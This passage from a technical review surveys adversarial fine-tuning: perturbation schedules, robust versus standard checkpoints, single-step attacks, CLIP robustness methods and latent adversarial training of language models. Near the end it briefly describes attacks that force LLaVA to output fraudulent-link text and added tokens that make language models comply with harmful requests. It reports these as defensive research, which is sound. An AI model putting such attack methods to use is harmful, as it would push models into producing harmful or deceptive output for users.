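The learning rate may explain the difference. Ngnawé and colleagues used AdamW with a warm-up only at the start of the run, so the rate was still near its peak when the attack was introduced at epoch 12. Swin also collapsed in Mo and colleagues' experiments when it was trained with AdamW at a full learning rate on full-strength attacks. Raising the perturbation size gradually may partly make up for the lack of a second warm-up. Repeating the abrupt switch with a new warm-up at epoch 12 would test this.

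Two other schedules did worse than the hand-set one. The first automatically starts increasing the perturbation size once validation accuracy stops improving, and continues until the end of training. For Swin on Aircraft, it reached 73.3% clean and 29.4% robust accuracy, slightly below the hand-set schedule. The second uses a random perturbation size for each epoch and reached only 30.1% clean and 7.9% robust accuracy, presumably because large perturbations can occur in the first few epochs.

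### What expected robustness rewards

When clean accuracy rises and robust accuracy falls, it isn't obvious which network is better. Ngnawé and colleagues propose to average accuracy over all perturbation sizes from zero to the target, and call the result expected robustness:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{[0,\varepsilon_g]}=\frac{1}{\varepsilon_g}\int_0^{\varepsilon_g}\mathrm{Acc}_{\varepsilon}\,d\varepsilon$$

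They estimate the integral by attacking the network with perturbation sizes that increase in steps of 1/255. By this measure, the schedule beats the fixed perturbation size in all 60 comparisons, 30 at each target.

If accuracy falls linearly as the perturbation grows, expected robustness is the average of clean and robust accuracy. The measured values are close to this average. The scheduled Swin on Dogs has 72.7% clean accuracy and 24.3% robust accuracy, which average to 48.5%, the same as its expected robustness. The metric therefore weights clean and robust accuracy about equally.

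That choice can hide a considerable loss of robustness. For a ResNet-50 on Caltech256 at 4/255, the schedule lowers robust accuracy from 40.0% to 34.7%, but expected robustness rises from 53.7% to 55.7% because clean accuracy improves by nine points.

Whether this counts as an improvement depends on the threat. The average suits a system that mostly receives clean images, with some perturbed ones of varying size. But an attacker who can change each colour value by up to 4/255 has no reason to stop at 1/255, so only accuracy at the full perturbation size matters against that attacker. Ngnawé and colleagues note that a weighting that fits the application can replace the uniform one.

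### The case for starting from a robust checkpoint

Before this work, most research on new tasks started from robust checkpoints, and several groups had concluded that there was no good alternative. In *TWINS*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a robust ImageNet ResNet-50 on five datasets. When they started from a standard ResNet-50 instead, clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 both fell considerably on CIFAR-10 and Caltech256. Ngnawé and colleagues quote them as calling robust pretraining "indispensable".

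Their own method, TWINS, is designed to preserve what the robust checkpoint learned in pretraining. It changes how the network uses batch normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside a network by their mean and standard deviation. TWINS runs two copies of the network with shared weights. One copy keeps the means and standard deviations from pretraining, the other computes them from the current batch, and each trains on half of the adversarial examples. Compared with plain adversarial fine-tuning, TWINS raised clean accuracy by 2.2 points and robust accuracy by 1.2 points on average.

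*Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2023) compares standard and robust checkpoints of ViT-B and Swin-B, fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and Caltech256 with PGD-7 at 8/255, using six methods that differ in how many weights they train. The robust checkpoint did better in every case. From a standard checkpoint, training all the weights worked best. Every method that trained only some of them stayed below 20% robust accuracy on Caltech256, and training only the head stayed below 5% on both datasets. A CLIP checkpoint, trained on far more images, did no better than the standard one.

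Hua and colleagues also measured how much robustness a robust checkpoint keeps after non-adversarial fine-tuning. Training only the head preserved most of it, but training all the weights on Caltech256 removed nearly all of it. For the fully fine-tuned Swin, 99% of the final robustness came from adversarial fine-tuning, compared with 13% when only the head was trained.

This led to their method, RoLI, which trains the head alone on adversarial examples and then adversarially fine-tunes the whole network from there. Training the head first presumably helps because a random head sends misleading gradients into the layers below it, and those layers have less to change once the head is trained. RoLI raised clean accuracy by an average of 3.9 points and robust accuracy by 2.4 across five datasets. It relies on features that are already robust, so it offers little to someone with a standard checkpoint.

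In *AutoLoRa*, Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli (2023) reached a similar conclusion with a method that trains a small added branch on clean images and the main network on adversarial ones. According to Ngnawé and colleagues, the method did worst when pretraining had not been adversarial.

All of this evidence comes from training at a fixed perturbation size, the setting in which standard checkpoints struggle. Ngnawé and colleagues also ran robust checkpoints on some of their datasets, so we can compare standard and robust checkpoints after training with the perturbation schedule. Each cell gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy at 4/255.

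| Network and dataset | Standard, fixed | Standard, schedule | Robust, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Aircraft | 8.4% / 2.9% | 53.1% / 11.1% | 63.1% / 41.8% |
| ViT-B, Aircraft | 6.4% / 2.8% | 58.6% / 13.2% | 63.0% / 43.3% |
| Swin-B, Aircraft | 7.7% / 4.8% | 73.8% / 32.0% | 74.0% / 56.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B, Aircraft | 7.6% / 4.5% | 78.4% / 38.0% | 78.3% / 62.0% |
| ResNet-50, Caltech256 | 67.5% / 40.0% | 76.6% / 34.7% | 71.3% / 48.8% |
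| ConvNeXt-B, Caltech256 | 83.3% / 61.5% | 89.4% / 61.5% | 85.2% / 67.1% |

The schedule closes most of the gap in clean accuracy between standard and robust checkpoints, and sometimes reverses it. A large gap in robust accuracy remains, about 24 points on Aircraft for the two strongest networks and 30 for the other two. So a network can learn the task without starting from a robust checkpoint, but the same type of network ends up far more robust if it does start from one.

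The CLIP ConvNeXt was an exception on Cars, where with the schedule it reached 90.9% clean and 74.1% robust accuracy, against 86.1% and 68.4% for the robust ConvNeXt-B. With a fixed perturbation size, it had reached only 2.8% and 1.6%. Hua and colleagues' finding that CLIP doesn't help may therefore depend on the fixed perturbation size too. But on Aircraft and Caltech256 the CLIP ConvNeXt stayed 11 and 14 points behind the robust one, so pretraining on a large clean dataset isn't a dependable substitute for robust pretraining.

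Almost all of the compute in these comparisons went into training the checkpoints. Fine-tuning on Aircraft for 50 epochs with seven attack steps processes about 1.3 million images, counting every pass, which is about one ordinary epoch on ImageNet. The robust ConvNeXt-B was trained for 300 epochs on ImageNet with three attack steps, or about 1,200 ordinary epochs. Training a robust checkpoint just for a small task would make no sense, but using a suitable public one adds no compute and improves robustness more than any perturbation schedule tested so far.

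### Forty checkpoints with tuned settings

Standard checkpoints did better in a benchmark by many of the same researchers. In *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, Heuillet, Bhagwatkar and colleagues (2025) compared 40 checkpoints, five of them robust, on six datasets of 1,020 to 6,922 training images each. They fine-tuned each checkpoint using ten-step APGD with the perturbation size fixed at 4/255, once with the usual adversarial loss and once with TRADES. For every combination, they searched for good settings for up to 140 minutes, including separate learning rates for the head and the rest of the network.

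They tested each network on clean images, on images with common corruptions such as blur and noise, and under AutoAttack with ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 perturbations. Across six datasets, this gives 30 accuracies per network. They ranked the networks on each test and added up the ranks.

After 50 epochs of fine-tuning all the weights, a standard ConvNeXt-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k ranked first, averaging 66% over the 30 tests. The best robust checkpoint, also a ConvNeXt-B, ranked ninth with 55%. It was pretrained only on ImageNet-1k, which is smaller, so the comparison mixes the effect of robustness with that of more data.

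Five pairs in the benchmark share both an architecture and a pretraining dataset, ordinary ImageNet. Dividing Heuillet and colleagues' total scores by 30 gives these average accuracies.

| Network | Standard, usual loss | Robust, usual loss | Standard, TRADES | Robust, TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 48% | 46% | 55% | 55% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 47% | 35% | 52% | 49% |
| ViT-B | 38% | 26% | 42% | 31% |
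| ResNet-50 | 26% | 39% | 30% | 33% |
| DeiT-S | 28% | 37% | 23% | 44% |

Neither robust nor standard checkpoints are consistently better. Starting from a robust checkpoint helps ResNet-50 and DeiT-S a great deal, makes almost no difference for ConvNeXt-B with TRADES, and hurts ViT-B. These results seem inconsistent with the claim that robust pretraining is indispensable.

Part of the disagreement comes from the score. Only one of the five tests uses the ℓ∞ attack that TWINS and RoLI were judged by, and its perturbation size is half as large. A standard checkpoint can therefore make up for weaker ℓ∞ robustness with better accuracy on clean or blurred images. Tuning may also matter, since a well-chosen pair of learning rates could prevent some of the failures that Ngnawé and colleagues saw with a fixed perturbation size. Neither benchmark combines the perturbation schedule with settings tuned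 this thoroughly, so it isn't clear how much the benefits of the schedule and tuning overlap.

The result reverses when training is short. Robust checkpoints took the first four places after five epochs, and the first three when Heuillet and colleagues trained only the head. For new tasks with few images, the very short runs that make adversarial fine-tuning attractive therefore work best from a robust checkpoint, but they still give poor accuracy. The highest average was 26% after five epochs and 30% with only the head trained.

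### One attack step instead of seven

Besides running fewer epochs, a user can reduce the compute per epoch with a single-step attack such as FGSM. By the usual count, an epoch takes eight units of compute with PGD-7 and two with FGSM, so switching to FGSM should cut the compute to a quarter. Zhao and Bagchi measured almost exactly that reduction on five datasets. Fine-tuning a Swin-B on Caltech256, for example, took 776 minutes with PGD-7 and 192 with FGSM, averaged over four ways of updating the weights.

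The loss in robustness was small. Against PGD-10, the Swin networks trained with FGSM were on average 0.39 points less robust at 4/255 and 1.39 points less robust at 8/255, and their clean accuracy was slightly higher. A ViT-B lost 1.85 points at 8/255. Results were similar on the two datasets where AutoAttack was used.

FGSM training from random weights at 8/255 often ends in catastrophic overfitting. A ResNet-50 that Zhao and Bagchi trained from scratch on Caltech256 lost nearly all its robustness to PGD, but none of the fine-tuned networks did at 4/255 or 8/255. These are the highest robust accuracies that Swin reached during training on Caltech256.

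| Perturbation size | All weights, PGD-7 | All weights, FGSM | Head only, PGD-7 | Head only, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 64.5% | 63.6% | 71.4% | 71.3% |
| 8/255 | 50.4% | 50.1% | 53.4% | 52.3% |
| 16/255 | 34.5% | 24.5% | 31.1% | 27.2% |
| 24/255 | 2.9% | 9.1% | 17.8% | 11.9% |

When FGSM was used to train all the weights, catastrophic overfitting began at 12/255 and became serious at 16/255, but it never appeared when only the head was trained, even at 32/255. FGSM still fell behind there because a single large step finds a weaker attack.

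Two known safeguards for single-step training were unnecessary at 8/255. A random starting point lowered average robust accuracy slightly, from 53.7% to 53.3%. GradAlign, which penalises changes in the direction of the gradient around each image, left average robust accuracy at 53.7% and took 51% more time.

However, Swin-B and ViT-B both started from robust checkpoints, trained on ImageNet at 4/255, which probably explains much of the stability. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that adversarial training makes the loss nearly linear around each image, which leaves FGSM almost as strong as PGD. From a standard checkpoint, FGSM would approximate PGD very poorly at first, making catastrophic overfitting more likely.

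Zhao and Bagchi didn't test a standard checkpoint. The nearest evidence is Singh and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, where a standard ConvNeXt-T trained with one attack step ended only 1.1 points less robust than with two. So a single step can work from a standard checkpoint at 4/255, at least for a task the network was already trained on. The experiment didn't test 8/255 or a new task. Gradually increasing the perturbation size might help in those cases, since FGSM and PGD produce more similar results when perturbations are small, but none of these studies combined such a schedule with a single-step attack.

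Single-step attacks also shorten RoLI, which needs two adversarial runs. On Dogs at 4/255, the two runs together took 749 minutes with PGD-7 and 182 with FGSM, and robust accuracy was 64.6% with either attack. Fine-tuning all the weights with PGD-7, starting from a random head, gave only 39.3%.

### Why training fewer weights saves little time

Several methods adapt a large network by changing only a small part of it. Linear probing trains only the head. BitFit trains the head and the biases, the constants that each layer adds to its output. Adapters are small new layers inserted between the existing ones. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps each chosen weight matrix W frozen and adds a product of two thin matrices:

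$$W' = W + BA$$

If W has 768 rows and 768 columns, it contains about 590,000 weights. With a rank of 32, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, so together they contain about 49,000 weights. Such methods save memory and often time in ordinary fine-tuning, but in adversarial fine-tuning the time saving mostly disappears, as Zhao and Bagchi's measurements for Swin on Caltech256 show.

| Weights trained | PGD-7 | FGSM |
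|---|---|---|
| All | 810 min | 231 min |
| Head and adapters | 796 min | 198 min |
| Head and biases | 779 min | 200 min |
| Head only | 719 min | 140 min |

Training only the head saves about 91 minutes with either attack, which is 40% of the run time with FGSM but only 11% with PGD-7.

If one attack step takes a minutes over the whole run and the weight updates take u, the PGD-7 run takes 7a + u and the FGSM run takes a + u. The timings give a = 96 and u = 135 when all the weights are trained. Training only the head lowers u to 43 but leaves a at 96. Both values of u almost exactly match the time these runs took without any attack, so this model seems to describe the run times well.

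An attack step takes as long with partial updates as with full ones, because the gradient still has to pass back through the frozen layers. Seven steps take about 675 minutes over the run, so even if updating the weights took no time, the run would be only 17% shorter.

This also weakens one of Heuillet and colleagues' practical suggestions. They found that linear probing results predict fairly well which checkpoints will do best when all the weights are trained, and they recommend probing as a way to choose a checkpoint that takes less compute. But with ten attack steps and the same 50 epochs, linear probing would take nearly as long as training all the weights.

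### Sparse updates from standard checkpoints

Most partial methods fail from a standard checkpoint because they are good at preserving robustness, and a standard checkpoint has none. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) presents a partial method that does better. Its checkpoints were pretrained on ImageNet and had 0% robust accuracy, so they are standard ones. The ViT-B already had 96.3% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, which suggests that it had also learned that task from clean images. If so, the experiments avoid the hardest part of the problem that Ngnawé and colleagues studied.

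Their method, SAFT, first runs one epoch of adversarial training and records how large the gradient of each weight is on average. It then selects the 5% of weights with the largest gradients in the main matrices of the transformer, and trains only those. All others keep their pretrained values:

$$\theta^{t+1}=\theta^{t}-\eta\,\big(m\odot\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^{t})\big)$$

The mask m is 1 for selected weights and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The results below are for ViT-B trained for 40 epochs at 8/255. The time and memory figures are for CIFAR-10. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs.

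| Weights trained | CIFAR-10: clean | AutoAttack | TinyImageNet: clean | AutoAttack | Time per step | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 85.0% | 41.2% | 58.8% | 14.9% | 1.12 s | 6.6 GiB |
| LoRA | 79.5% | 38.6% | 55.5% | 4.9% | 1.63 s | 6.1 GiB |
| SAFT | 82.6% | 41.6% | 54.4% | 14.3% | 1.11 s | 5.6 GiB |

SAFT matches the robustness of full training on both datasets but loses two to four points of clean accuracy. LoRA does slightly worse on CIFAR-10 and far worse on TinyImageNet, much as the partial methods of Hua and colleagues did on Caltech256. With other networks, SAFT's accuracy under AutoAttack is below that of full training, by 2.1 points for ViT-S and 2.7 for Swin-B.

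Robust accuracy depends heavily on which weights are trained. Under PGD-20, SAFT reached 44.4%, compared with 11.9% when Wang, Ding and Wang trained a random 5% of the weights instead and 25.4% when they chose the weights with the largest gradients on clean images. The number of weights hardly matters, since training just 1% of them still gave 40.8% under AutoAttack.

The correction needed to make a standard checkpoint robust can be small in the sense that it changes very few weights, although those few may change a lot. Other sets of weights might work too. When Wang, Ding and Wang repeated the selection at the end of training, only 58% of the chosen weights were the same as at the start.

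None of this shortens training. Each SAFT step takes as long as a step of full training, since the program still computes all the gradients and then discards most of them, and the selection adds an extra epoch. LoRA is 46% slower than full training here, probably because every pass of every attack step also uses its added matrices. Wang, Ding and Wang state that their method saves neither time nor computation.

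The saving from updating only selected weights is in memory, because the optimiser has to store its running averages only for those weights. The saving grows with the size of the network and, by their estimate, would reach 4.5 GiB for a ViT-H with 632 million weights trained with Adam. That could determine whether the network fits on a particular graphics card.

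## Image-text encoders and language models

CLIP was originally trained on 400 million image-caption pairs for 32 epochs. It processed 12.8 billion images in total, equivalent to about 10,000 passes over ImageNet. Running a ten-step attack on every image would multiply the work by up to 11. Few groups have enough compute for this, so fine-tuning is the usual way to make such a model robust, as it is for language models.

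A standard checkpoint already exists for these models, but people use CLIP for thousands of tasks that the fine-tuning data doesn't cover, and fine-tuning can make CLIP worse at them.

### TeCoA: class names as the last layer

CLIP has an image encoder φ and a text encoder ψ, which turn images and texts into vectors of the same length. To classify an image, it compares the image's vector with the vectors of sentences such as "A photo of a dog", one for each class, and picks the class whose vector is closest. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the network needs no training on those classes.

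TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies ordinary adversarial training to this classifier. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, write its loss as

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;-\log\frac{e^{f_y(z)}}{\sum_{k}e^{f_k(z)}},\qquad f_k(z)=\cos\big(\phi(z),\psi(t_k)\big)$$

The text encoder turns a sentence tₖ for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes into a vector, and these vectors stay fixed. The score fₖ is the cosine similarity between the vector for class k and the image encoder's output for the attacked image z. PGD searches for the z that raises the loss most, and the weight update then changes only the image encoder. The text vectors serve as the classifier's last layer, so training doesn't start with a randomly initialized one.

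Mao and colleagues trained a ViT-B for ten ImageNet epochs with two attack steps at a perturbation size of 1/255, which takes 30 passes over ImageNet. Schlarmann and colleagues trained the larger ViT-L with the same loss for only two epochs, but with PGD-10 at 2/255 or 4/255, which takes 22 passes. They estimate this at about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP. That figure includes the attack steps, since 22 passes over ImageNet come to 28 million image passes, or 0.2% of CLIP's 12.8 billion.

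### FARE: keeping every image where it was

Schlarmann and colleagues see two problems with TeCoA. Its loss involves only the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so training can distort how images relate to other text. The loss also uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of a vector, so training can change the lengths arbitrarily. This doesn't harm zero-shot classification, but many larger systems use CLIP's vectors without normalizing them.

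Their own method, FARE, needs neither labels nor the text encoder:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

In FARE, a frozen copy of the original encoder, φ_org, computes the vector of the clean image x. PGD searches for the perturbed image z whose vector in the new encoder is farthest from that clean vector, and the weight update then moves z's vector back toward it. ARREST adds a similar distillation penalty to a label-based loss, whereas FARE has no other loss term.

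The unperturbed image is one of the permitted choices of z, so a small loss also means that clean images keep their old vectors. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that this protects zero-shot classification. For any text t,

$$\big|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_{\text{org}}(x),\psi(t))\big|\le\frac{2\,\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2}{\max\big(\|\phi(x)\|_2,\|\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2\big)}$$

For example, if an image's vector moves by 5% of its length, its similarity to any text changes by at most 0.1. The bound holds for all texts, including those of classes that never occur in training. The bound is more useful when the loss is smaller, and two epochs of training don't bring the loss to zero.

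### What two epochs achieve

Schlarmann and colleagues tested the encoders on ImageNet and 13 other datasets, using the two versions of PGD from AutoAttack. They also put each encoder into LLaVA, a system that passes CLIP's image vectors to a language model, which describes the image or answers questions about it. They replaced only the encoder and didn't retrain the language model. The last two columns give LLaVA's CIDEr scores, which measure how closely its captions for images in the COCO dataset match those written by people.

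| Encoder (training ε) | ImageNet: clean | 4/255 | 13 other datasets: clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | Captions: clean | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 115.5 | 3.1 |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 80.2% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% | 98.4 | 30.3 |
| FARE (2/255) | 74.2% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% | 109.9 | 31.0 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% | 88.3 | 35.3 |
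| FARE (4/255) | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% | 102.4 | 40.9 |

On ImageNet, TeCoA is far more robust than FARE, as expected, because it trains with ImageNet's labels. FARE's main advantage is that it keeps about seven points more clean accuracy on the other datasets. Its robustness on those datasets is similar to TeCoA's when both train at 4/255, but lower against 4/255 attacks when both train at 2/255.

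Trained at 4/255, FARE still loses 12 points of clean accuracy on average over the 13 datasets. On EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, its accuracy falls from 62.6% to 18.3%. TeCoA loses 19 points on average and more than half of its accuracy at identifying car models.

TeCoA's 44.3% on ImageNet is a good result for two epochs, slightly above the 42.8% that Liu and colleagues reached from CLIP's image encoder alone. Keeping the text encoder may have helped, but TeCoA also used a larger network (ViT-L rather than ViT-B).

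In trials with FARE on a ViT-B, a peak learning rate of 0.0001 gave 20.2% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, and a rate of 0.00001 gave 14.8%. Schlarmann and colleagues chose the lower rate because it kept 4.2 points more clean accuracy on the other datasets. A user who cares mainly about ImageNet could therefore get more robustness from the same number of epochs with the higher rate.

They also tested an attack that tries to make LLaVA output a particular sentence, such as one linking to a fraudulent website. At 4/255, the attack succeeded in all 150 trials with the original encoder and in none with the encoders trained at 4/255. This protection doesn't extend far beyond the perturbation size used in training. When another group repeated the test at 16/255, the attack succeeded in 65% of trials against FARE and 27% against TeCoA.

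### Later variants of light fine-tuning

Several groups have since changed the loss but kept the runs short. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), methods such as PMG-AFT and TGA-ZSR add terms to TeCoA's loss. The paper's own method, QT-AFT, tries to improve the text that guides training.

TeCoA and FARE protect only CLIP's image encoder, so an attacker who can change the text faces an undefended text encoder. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) applies FARE's approach to the text encoder, training it so that its vector for an altered text stays close to the original encoder's vector for the unaltered text.

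Results from these papers are hard to compare because the papers use different perturbation sizes. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) trains a ViT-B in two settings, one with two attack steps at 1/255 and one with ten steps at 2/255. Even the larger perturbation is only half the 4/255 usual on ImageNet.

### Encoders trained on billions of attacked images

The alternative is to attack the images throughout CLIP's training. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) did this in *Double Visual Defense*, using a ViT-H (about twice the size of ViT-L) and about a billion images from the web. In the resulting model, ΔCLIP, the image encoder was trained adversarially from the start, while the text encoder came from clean pretraining and stayed frozen.

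They compared ΔCLIP with TeCoA and FARE encoders trained at 4/255. The averages over nine other datasets follow from their individual results.

| Encoder | ImageNet: clean | ImageNet: 4/255 | Nine other datasets: clean | Nine other datasets: 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, 336-pixel version | 76.6% | 0% | 72.7% | 0% |
| TeCoA | 74.9% | 42.5% | 47.8% | 23.3% |
| FARE | 70.8% | 35.4% | 56.6% | 23.8% |
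| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% | 73.0% | 56.3% |

ΔCLIP is 17.5 points more robust than TeCoA on ImageNet and more than 30 points more robust than either TeCoA or FARE on the other datasets. It also matches the original CLIP's clean accuracy, while TeCoA and FARE fall well short of it outside ImageNet. In LLaVA, ΔCLIP's caption score at 4/255 was 100.1, compared with 52.8 for FARE and 41.1 for TeCoA.

Wang and colleagues suspect that short fine-tuning overfits to ImageNet because its images aren't varied enough. The results fit this idea, since ΔCLIP's lead over FARE is much wider on other datasets. EuroSAT is an exception, with robust accuracy of only 5.0% for ΔCLIP and 11.1% for FARE. The lead is largest on car models, where ΔCLIP has 88.0% robust accuracy and FARE 12.7%, but this probably has a further cause. An undefended CLIP trained on a different web collection already classified cars 12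 points more accurately than the original CLIP, so the choice of web data affects how well a model recognizes cars.

Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *Robust-LLaVA* without doing any adversarial training themselves. They built two of the public AdvXL encoders into LLaVA. With the larger encoder, the COCO caption score at 4/255 was 76.6, compared with 35.1 with FARE.

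Unlike ΔCLIP, these encoders did worse than FARE on clean images. They scored 110.4 on captioning, against FARE's 117.3, and their accuracy on questions about text in images was 24.3%, against 33.4%. The final training phase on ImageNet may be responsible, because ImageNet classes have little to do with reading text. Malik and colleagues also trained LLaVA's language components together with their encoders, while FARE uses components fitted to the original CLIP. This difference may explain part of the gain in robustness.

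### How much compute the gap represents

The fine-tuned and the web-scale encoders differ in almost everything that could affect robustness.

| | TeCoA and FARE | ΔCLIP | AdvXL encoders in LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights of the image encoder | Original CLIP | Random | Random |
| Network | ViT-L | ViT-H | ViT-H or ViT-g |
| Data for adversarial training | ImageNet | Web images with captions | Web images with captions, then ImageNet |
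| Images processed | 2.6 million | 5.8 billion | About 5.2 billion |
| Final perturbation size in training | 2/255 or 4/255 | 8/255 | 4/255 |

Wang and colleagues limited compute by training mostly on small images with few attack steps, as AdvXL does. A vision transformer's compute per image is roughly proportional to the number of patches, so compared with a 224-pixel image, a 112-pixel image takes a quarter of the compute and a 336-pixel image takes 2.25 times as much. The three stages of the run can therefore all be measured in passes at 224 pixels.

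| Stage | Images | Attack steps | Image size | Equivalent passes at 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.12 billion | 2 | 112 | 3.8 billion |
| 2 | 512 million | 3 | 224 | 2.0 billion |
| 3 | 128 million | 4 | 336 | 1.4 billion |

ΔCLIP's training took about 7.3 billion passes in total, 260 times the 28 million that FARE needs. ΔCLIP's ViT-H is also about twice as large as FARE's ViT-L, so it took more than 500 times the compute of FARE's adversarial phase. The run lasted about a week on a large pod of Google's TPU v4 chips.

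The ratio is very different if CLIP's clean training is included. By the same measure, the original CLIP took 12.8 billion passes through a ViT-L, and ΔCLIP took the equivalent of about 15 billion. Training a CLIP with the original recipe and then fine-tuning it would therefore take only about a sixth less compute than ΔCLIP. This comparison favors adversarial pretraining, because small images would reduce the compute for clean pretraining too. A clean run on ΔCLIP's schedule would take about 2.1 billion passes, so the attacks multiplied the work by 3.5. The text encoder's clean training is additional.

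Almost everyone downloads CLIP rather than training it, though, so the choice is between adversarially fine-tuning it with 28 million passes and adversarially training a new model with several billion. The missing experiment is a longer fine-tuning run. FARE needs no labels, so it could be run on web images for ten or a hundred times as long, starting from the original CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues used ImageNet only to stay comparable with TeCoA. A longer run would show how much of the gap comes from the standard checkpoint and how much from training for only two epochs on a narrow dataset. In the ImageNet results of Liu and colleagues, the starting weights hardly mattered after long training, which suggests that most of the gap comes from the short training and the data.

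One result in *Double Visual Defense* counts against standard checkpoints. Wang and colleagues also adversarially trained the whole of LLaVA, using images perturbed to make the language model predict the wrong next word. Starting from ΔCLIP, this raised accuracy on a set of visual questions at 8/255 from 41.1% to 52.4%, although clean accuracy fell from 74.8% to 69.5%. When training started from the original CLIP, the model collapsed. Raising the perturbation size gradually might prevent this without adversarial pretraining, since it prevented similar collapses that Ngnawé and colleagues saw on small image datasets.

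### When the input is text

Language models read text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker has to replace tokens or add new ones, because a token can't be changed by a small amount such as 4/255, as a pixel can. The threat model therefore usually limits how many tokens the attacker may add and where. The added text can look like nonsense to a reader, whereas a perturbed image is supposed to look unchanged.

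The goal of training can also differ. When a language model is used as a classifier, such as a spam filter, adversarial fine-tuning works much as it does for images. The model trains on attacked messages with their correct labels, and robust accuracy has its usual meaning.

If the goal is refusal, the desired output is a whole response that declines a harmful request, even when an attacker has added text designed to make the model comply. Training raises the probability of refusing these requests, but it must also include harmless ones, because a model can reach perfect robustness by refusing everything. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) proposes defining the target by joint limits on how often attacks succeed, how often the model refuses harmless requests, and how much capability it loses. A person or another model also has to judge whether a response is harmful, which adds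 a source of error that classification doesn't have.

The two most detailed accounts of compute both use classifiers for this reason. One is by Canale, and the other is *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026). He, Lin and colleagues expect their compute savings to carry over to models that generate text, but leave open whether the robustness would.

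### Why perturbing internal values takes less compute

A gradient gives only a rough guess at which token to replace, because it describes small changes and replacing a token is a large one. Token-level attacks therefore try many candidates at each step and keep the best one.

A language model turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, before doing anything else. Embeddings and the values in later layers are continuous, so PGD works on them as it does on pixels. Latent adversarial training (LAT) attacks the values at one layer. With H(x) for those values and δ for the perturbation, He and colleagues minimise

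$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f(x;\,H(x)+\delta),\,y\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean text, and the second is the loss when the network continues from the perturbed values. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) does the same but perturbs the embeddings.

He and colleagues estimate compute with a common approximation. For a model with N weights, each token takes 2N operations in a forward pass, another 2N to carry the gradient back to the input, and another 2N to compute the gradient for the weights. A PGD step needs only the first two, so it takes 4N. In their setup, a step of the token search also tests 128 candidates, which adds 128 forward passes, for a total of 260N. One step of token search thus takes as much compute as 65 steps of PGD on the embeddings.

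The same approximation works for images too. An ordinary training pass takes 6N and an attack step only 4N, so an epoch with K attack steps should take (4K+6)/6 times as long as a clean one. That gives 5.7 for PGD-7 and 7.7 for PGD-10, much closer to the measured times than the K+1 rule's estimates.

### What a training step costs with each method

He and colleagues fine-tuned three pretrained language models on clean data to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then trained them adversarially with each method. R2D2, the token-level method, stores attacked texts and reuses them, which spreads the search over many training steps. Compute is in trillions of operations per training example of 512 tokens, and attack success is the share of correctly classified reviews whose classification a gradient-guided token attack could flip.

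| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: compute | Attack success | Pythia-1.4B: compute | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 97% | – | 97% |
| R2D2 (tokens) | 3,750 | 58% | 162 | 19% |
| CAT (embeddings) | 185 | 8% | 32 | 19% |
| LAT (hidden layer) | 167 | 2% | 29 | 14% |
| Low-rank method of He and colleagues | 140 | 15% | 20 | 33% |

LAT uses about a sixth of R2D2's compute on the smaller model and less than a twentieth on the larger one, and it makes both more robust than R2D2 does. R2D2 might catch up with more rounds of training, but that would take still more compute.

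A perturbed hidden state may not correspond to any text that an attacker could write, so training on such states doesn't always protect against real attacks. On PasswordMatch, a task with inputs of 12 to 20 tokens, the token attack succeeded 88% of the time after LAT and 4% after R2D2. Adding ten tokens changes such a short input a lot, and the latent perturbations apparently didn't prepare the model for a change that large.

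The method of He and colleagues reduces the compute LAT needs in two ways. First, it freezes the model and trains only a low-rank correction to the hidden values at one layer, with at most 0.02% as many weights as the model. Second, it computes the attack on a copy of the model with a quarter of the neurons removed from the feed-forward blocks (the parts of each layer that process tokens separately).

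Putting Pythia-1.4B's settings into their formulas shows where the saving comes from, in multiples of N per token.

| | LAT | Low-rank method |
|---|---|---|
| Eight attack steps | 28.7 | 23.4 |
| Weight update, including the clean pass | 14.0 | 5.8 |
| Total | 42.7 | 29.2 |

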